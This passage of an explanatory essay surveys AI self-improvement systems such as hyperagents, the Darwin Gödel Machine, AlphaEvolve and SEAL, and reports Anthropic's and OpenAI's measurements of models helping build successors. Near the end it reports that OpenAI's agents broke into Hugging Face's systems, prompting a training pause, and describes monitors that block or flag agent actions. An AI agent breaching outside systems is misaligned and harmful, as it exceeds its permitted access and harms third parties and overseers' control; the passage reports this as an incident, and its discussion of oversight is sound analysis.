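| Hyperagent with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did at least as well as the version that people had adapted by hand, so it saved some human engineering, but the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. The improvement in judging papers also looks larger than it was, because the starting agent scored zero only for failing to give its answers in the required format. A coin toss would score about 0.5 if the papers were evenly divided.

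A better test of the meta agent is whether it can help with work it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from these runs and set them to produce agents that grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds, so that it couldn't learn anything more about improvement along the way:

| Carried over from earlier runs | Improvement after 50 rounds |
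|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, it had written a tool to track scores and a memory to store its conclusions. In one note, it recorded that a change had made an agent accept 94% of papers, and it planned a correction. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that such a system can improve its ability to improve.

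The gains did not compound much, however. The researchers also ran the complete system for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. It reached 0.640 when it started with the experienced hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience gave it an early advantage but hardly changed its final score. A human-designed grader scored 0.670. Starting from that grader, the system raised the score to 0.700, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark.

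The models, tasks, tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

The process can be wasteful. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), by another group, ran hyperagents on programming tasks for 40 generations. A new agent qualified for full testing if it solved four of ten preliminary tasks, and in the median run only two of the 40 generations (5%) did. Adding a component that predicts the effect of an edit raised this share to 45%. Without it, the agents seem to have been poor at predicting what their edits would do.

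### Rewriting algorithms and weights

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same method to other programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes (Novikov et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method.

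AlphaEvolve also improved part of the process that produces its own models. It made an important piece of the low-level code for training Gemini 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one, because Google would need about 69 successive gains of 1% to halve the training time. Faster code also doesn't necessarily make the next Gemini better at finding faster code, and the chips limit how fast the code can run.

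SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changes a model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model a passage of text and had it write study notes. They trained a copy of the model on the notes, then asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then trained the original model to write notes like those that had led to the best answers.

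Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, and training on the model's first notes gave 39.7%. After the model learned to write better notes, this rose to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. Because the model improved the way it learned, SEAL is in this respect more like a seed AI than a system that edits only its scaffold. But the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones, and it couldn't change its training method, which people had written.

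### Agents that run experiments

Some recent systems improve agents that do machine-learning research. Such an agent writes code for an experiment, runs it without supervision, and uses the result to decide what to try next. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that agents from a self-improvement run also did better on benchmarks that weren't used to select them. Some of the largest gains were on WeatherBench 2, where the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, even though the run had included no weather forecasting.

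That result is good evidence that the agents became better researchers, but it doesn't show that they became better at improving research agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that comparing a changing improver with a frozen one, as the DGM's control run did, tests whether adaptation is valuable. To find out whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, researchers have to give both the same starting program and compare what they produce.

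AIDE² is a research agent that accepts a change to itself only after a hidden test. Its developers compared the agent it had discovered with the one people had designed by having each run the improvement process three times from the same start. The results were 0.780 and 0.782, which the developers called inconclusive. Three runs each might be too few to detect a small difference, but the results show no sign that self-improvement had begun to compound.

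*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that such a comparison should count the tests, model use and computation that each improver needs. Otherwise a system that has only searched for longer may appear to have become better at making improvements.

The cost can also outweigh the gain. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that automatically designed agents were sometimes cost-effective, but that their better performance rarely justified the extra cost of designing and running them. Suppose a $22,000 run produces an agent that solves 30 more tasks in every hundred, each worth $10, but costs $1 more per task to run. The net gain is $200 per hundred tasks, so the run pays for itself after 11,000 tasks. If a better model comes out before then, the scaffold may no longer be needed.

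### How close they come to a seed AI

The main systems differ in what they can rewrite and how far they have got:

| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed | How it judges a change | Result | Where it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | A short improver program | Model and scoring function | Quality of the solutions that the improver finds | 75.1% against 21.2% on a new logic problem | Gains in the first one to three rounds; losses with weaker models |
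| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and working methods | Models, selection rule and suggestions procedure | Up to 200 programming tasks | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench | Unknown, since the run stopped after 80 rounds |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and working methods | Model and selection rule | Programming tasks that an agent's descendants solve | 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Roughly level with the best human-designed agents |
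| Hyperagents | The agent and its improvement procedure | Models, tasks, tests and selection rule | Test scores for each kind of work | 0.0 to 0.710 on paper decisions | 0.61 to 0.64 on mathematics grading |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and low-level training code | Models during the search | An automatic test for each problem | Training time for Gemini 1% shorter | The speed limit of the chips |
| SEAL | A model's weights | Training method and tests | Answers after training on its own notes | 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about a passage | New lessons displace old ones |

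The first four resemble a seed AI. The part that rewrites itself is short, readable source code, and it can start out very simple. A small team can write it; the DGM had five authors. The program improves itself by working on its own code, as Yudkowsky intended a seed AI to do, and people don't have to approve each change.

The resemblance is much weaker if the system includes the model. The DGM's first agent relied on Claude for its ability to program. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is at least a thousand times the cost of a DGM run. A small team can build the scaffold cheaply because another company has already paid to train the model.

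How well the rewritten program works also depends largely on the model. The DGM's final SWE-bench scaffold scored 33.0% with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference almost as large as the gain from the entire run. A better scaffold can help a model use more of its abilities, but it can do much less to make up for abilities the model lacks.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes this point formally. If the model and the other outside resources stay fixed, then under certain conditions one unchanging program could simulate the whole process, including every edit. Self-modification can make such a system faster and better at its work, but can't let it compute anything that was impossible in principle with those resources. This is a weak limit, since it also applies to a superintelligence running on an ordinary computer. The quality of the fixed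 model will probably limit these systems much sooner.

A program closer to a seed AI would use its improved abilities to train a better model, which would then make the next changes. Zhang and colleagues had this in mind for the DGM, whose agents could in principle rewrite their own training code, but left it for future work because training a model takes a lot of computation.

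## Self-improvement inside AI companies

Training a better model costs far more than rewriting a scaffold, but AI companies train new models anyway, and their current models do much of the work. People choose the goals, while models write most of the code, run experiments and monitor training, which runs on large computing clusters. The company's researchers then use the new model to build the next one.

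In this loop, a model helps build its successor rather than rewriting itself. Its own weights stay the same, and the improvement appears in the next model. Most of the evidence about how well this works comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's measurements of themselves, and outsiders can check very little of it.

### From a proposal to a new model

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists the steps in developing a new model. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it and build the software to test it at scale. They look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run, which produces the new model. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

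Suppose a researcher thinks that a model would learn more from mathematics texts if it saw them late in training. She has agents write the code and run the first tests. The times in this table are invented:

| Step | Days without agents | Days with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the idea | 5 | 5 |
| Write the code and evaluations | 20 | 2 |
| Run and analyse small experiments | 15 | 10 |
| Review the code and results | 5 | 5 |
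| Test the idea at a larger scale | 20 | 20 |
| Core training run | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 125 | 102 |

The agents write the code ten times as fast, but the new model arrives only about 1.2 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as quickly as its Claude models write it.

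The researcher can spend the days she saves on other ideas, so the core run may include more improvements even if it takes as long as before. But she needs compute to test those ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Anthropic had a group of Claude agents research whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The project's scale ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that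 Anthropic sells.

OpenAI claimed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a new, smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who discuss the claim in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this contribution. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show that Sol could help build a model better than itself, because Luna was smaller than Sol.

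### Anthropic's measurements

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its production software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Neither figure accounts for who decided what the code should do, and engineers still directed and reviewed most of this work.

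A second measurement comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

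This is a large improvement on a task that matters for AI research, but Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world figure, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and well-tuned code leaves much less. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of Google's training code, the whole training run became only 1% shorter.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, showed a model only what had happened up to then, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the person had done. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

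These were moments when the person had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models did better than the person only about 20% of the time. If half of a researcher's decisions were bad and half were good, a model with those two rates would do better on about 42% of them. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than the 64%, because the test stayed the same. But Claude judged all the results, so any taste it shares with other versions of itself would raise their scores.

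In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and install the solution without human involvement.

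Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and notes that its own models did the rating.

Even a steady improvement could produce a jump from 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose Claude's share of a typical task rises by 3 percentage points a month, from 40% to 58%, and a task counts as AI-led once that share passes half. Most typical tasks would then become AI-led at around the same time. The index also counts work, and 26% of the work may account for much more or much less than 26% of the progress.

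### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

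By the middle of August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth, enough to pay for a Darwin Gödel Machine run about every three days. Altogether, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, a count that includes any time spent on dead ends. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

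According to OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

The most convincing evidence that the agents are useful comes from OpenAI, where several teams have held office hours to help researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI had much more compute by then, though, so the agents can't be credited with the whole increase.

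### From lines of code to faster research

Anthropic's estimates of the benefit get smaller as they get closer to research progress:

| What Anthropic estimated | Gain |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' own output with Mythos Preview against no AI, March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Speed of AI research inside the company, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than twice |

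Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The second is the median answer in a poll of 130 employees, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The third comes from Anthropic's Risk Report, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes it.

Surveys like this one are weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential 2025 study that measured engineers' work and found that AI had made them less productive. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticized a staff survey in it for its sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions. METR thought readers could learn little from the results about the overall level of risk. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility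 that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

Even accurate answers would leave a gap between the second row and the third, because an engineer who finishes four times as much work may still wait for the same experiments. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so research didn't reach any result four years sooner.

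### Two research questions without an answer sheet

Most tests of AI research ability give the agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a program. Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens without one. They found two research teams that had each submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made it public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, internet access, and chips for its experiments. Members of the two teams then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

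The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran experiments that used hundreds of hours of chip time, and produced complete papers. In a survey before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when a model's incoming data differ from its training data. The agent tried six hand-designed signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own automatic reviewer had raised the same objection, that six failures couldn't rule out every other signal.

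The agents' reviewing tools found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a different approach. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

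Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar results. Two questions are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on such open-ended research.

Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already very good at this. If Anthropic is right, agents could speed up AI considerably while remaining poor at the kind of research that Kirgis and colleagues tested. But somebody still has to notice when a series of small fixes has stopped working, and the two agents in that study were bad at noticing this.

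### Whether recursive self-improvement has begun

People who disagree about recursive self-improvement often mean different things by it. Cunningham and colleagues observe that almost every technology in history qualifies if the term only means that a technology contributes to its own improvement. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself, and says "we are not there yet".

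Anthropic's Amodei nevertheless wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. In the same essay he called for regulation and a broader slowdown, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar appeal for companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory, Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems could soon be able to design, build and train better ones without people, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In May he put the chance that such a system would exist by the end of 2028 at 60%.

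The writer Ramez Naam disagreed that September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), where he interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Cunningham and colleagues come closer to measuring the feedback loop itself, and they judge it "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

Their estimate, a 9% gain in research productivity per point of AI ability against the 15% needed, relies on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If the true gain was at most twofold, which would fit the company's own view of its research speed, each of the 16 points added no more than

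2^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%

That halves the strength of the loop, from about 0.56 to 0.28, when it needs to be above 1.

Both figures are averages over more than a year, however, so they could hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose fourfold, but the first 8 points multiplied it by only 1.2 and the last 8 multiplied it by 3.3. The recent gain would then be 16% per point, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

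They also describe an uneven acceleration, in which AI might improve very quickly at tasks that can be checked automatically, such as making code faster, and much more slowly at everything else. This would fit both the 52-fold speed-up and the two rejected papers. It could be one of their temporary growth spurts, or it could spread to other tasks if the agents happened to find a much better way of learning.

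On present evidence, AI self-improvement inside companies is recursive in a weak sense, because better models make their developers somewhat faster at producing the next ones. It is reasonable to say that this process has begun, but showing that it now drives itself would require a much larger effect than any company has reported.

### How the loop differs from a seed AI

Yudkowsky's plan of 1999 and the companies' practice in 2026 both have an AI that helps to make a better AI, but they have little else in common:

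| | Seed AI in the 1999 plan | AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ability | Below human level | Hours of skilled programming without help |
| What changes | The program's own code and design | Training code, data and tools, and then a new set of weights |
| Who judges a change | Increasingly the program itself | Automatic tests, other copies of the model, and people |
| Time | A few days for the final run | About five months between Anthropic's best models of November 2025 and April 2026 |
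| Cost | Perhaps a couple of million dollars for the final run | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a large training run, besides the experiments |

A company can improve its tools and training code every day, but its researchers have to wait months for a model with better abilities, which limits how quickly gains can build on one another. By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine finished 80 rounds in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours.

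People still make the main decisions, though they see less and less of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it ran and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work every week, of which about 50 reached a person. Claude also checks new code for faults before Anthropic merges it. The company tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website.

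People can also stop the loop, at least in part. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its newest model, Astra, and within a week the computing power for models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. People outside a company can block the data centres it relies on, which a seed AI running in a basement would not need. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

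The biggest difference is how late self-improvement begins. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. It was trained on more text than any human could read and was one of the most capable programs that existed, yet the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day did not rise that year. That amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and rose faster in 2026, when it could complete tasks of about 12 hours.

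Claude's contribution grew partly because the models improved and partly because Anthropic gave it tools in 2025 to run code itself. Before that, engineers had copied its suggestions into their own files. Earlier models might have contributed more with the same tools. But weak models gained little or even got worse when the Self-Taught Optimizer had them improve its code, which suggests that tools alone weren't enough. By the time Claude could help much with its successors, people had already spent years and enormous amounts of compute on the early improvements that a seed AI was supposed to make by itself.
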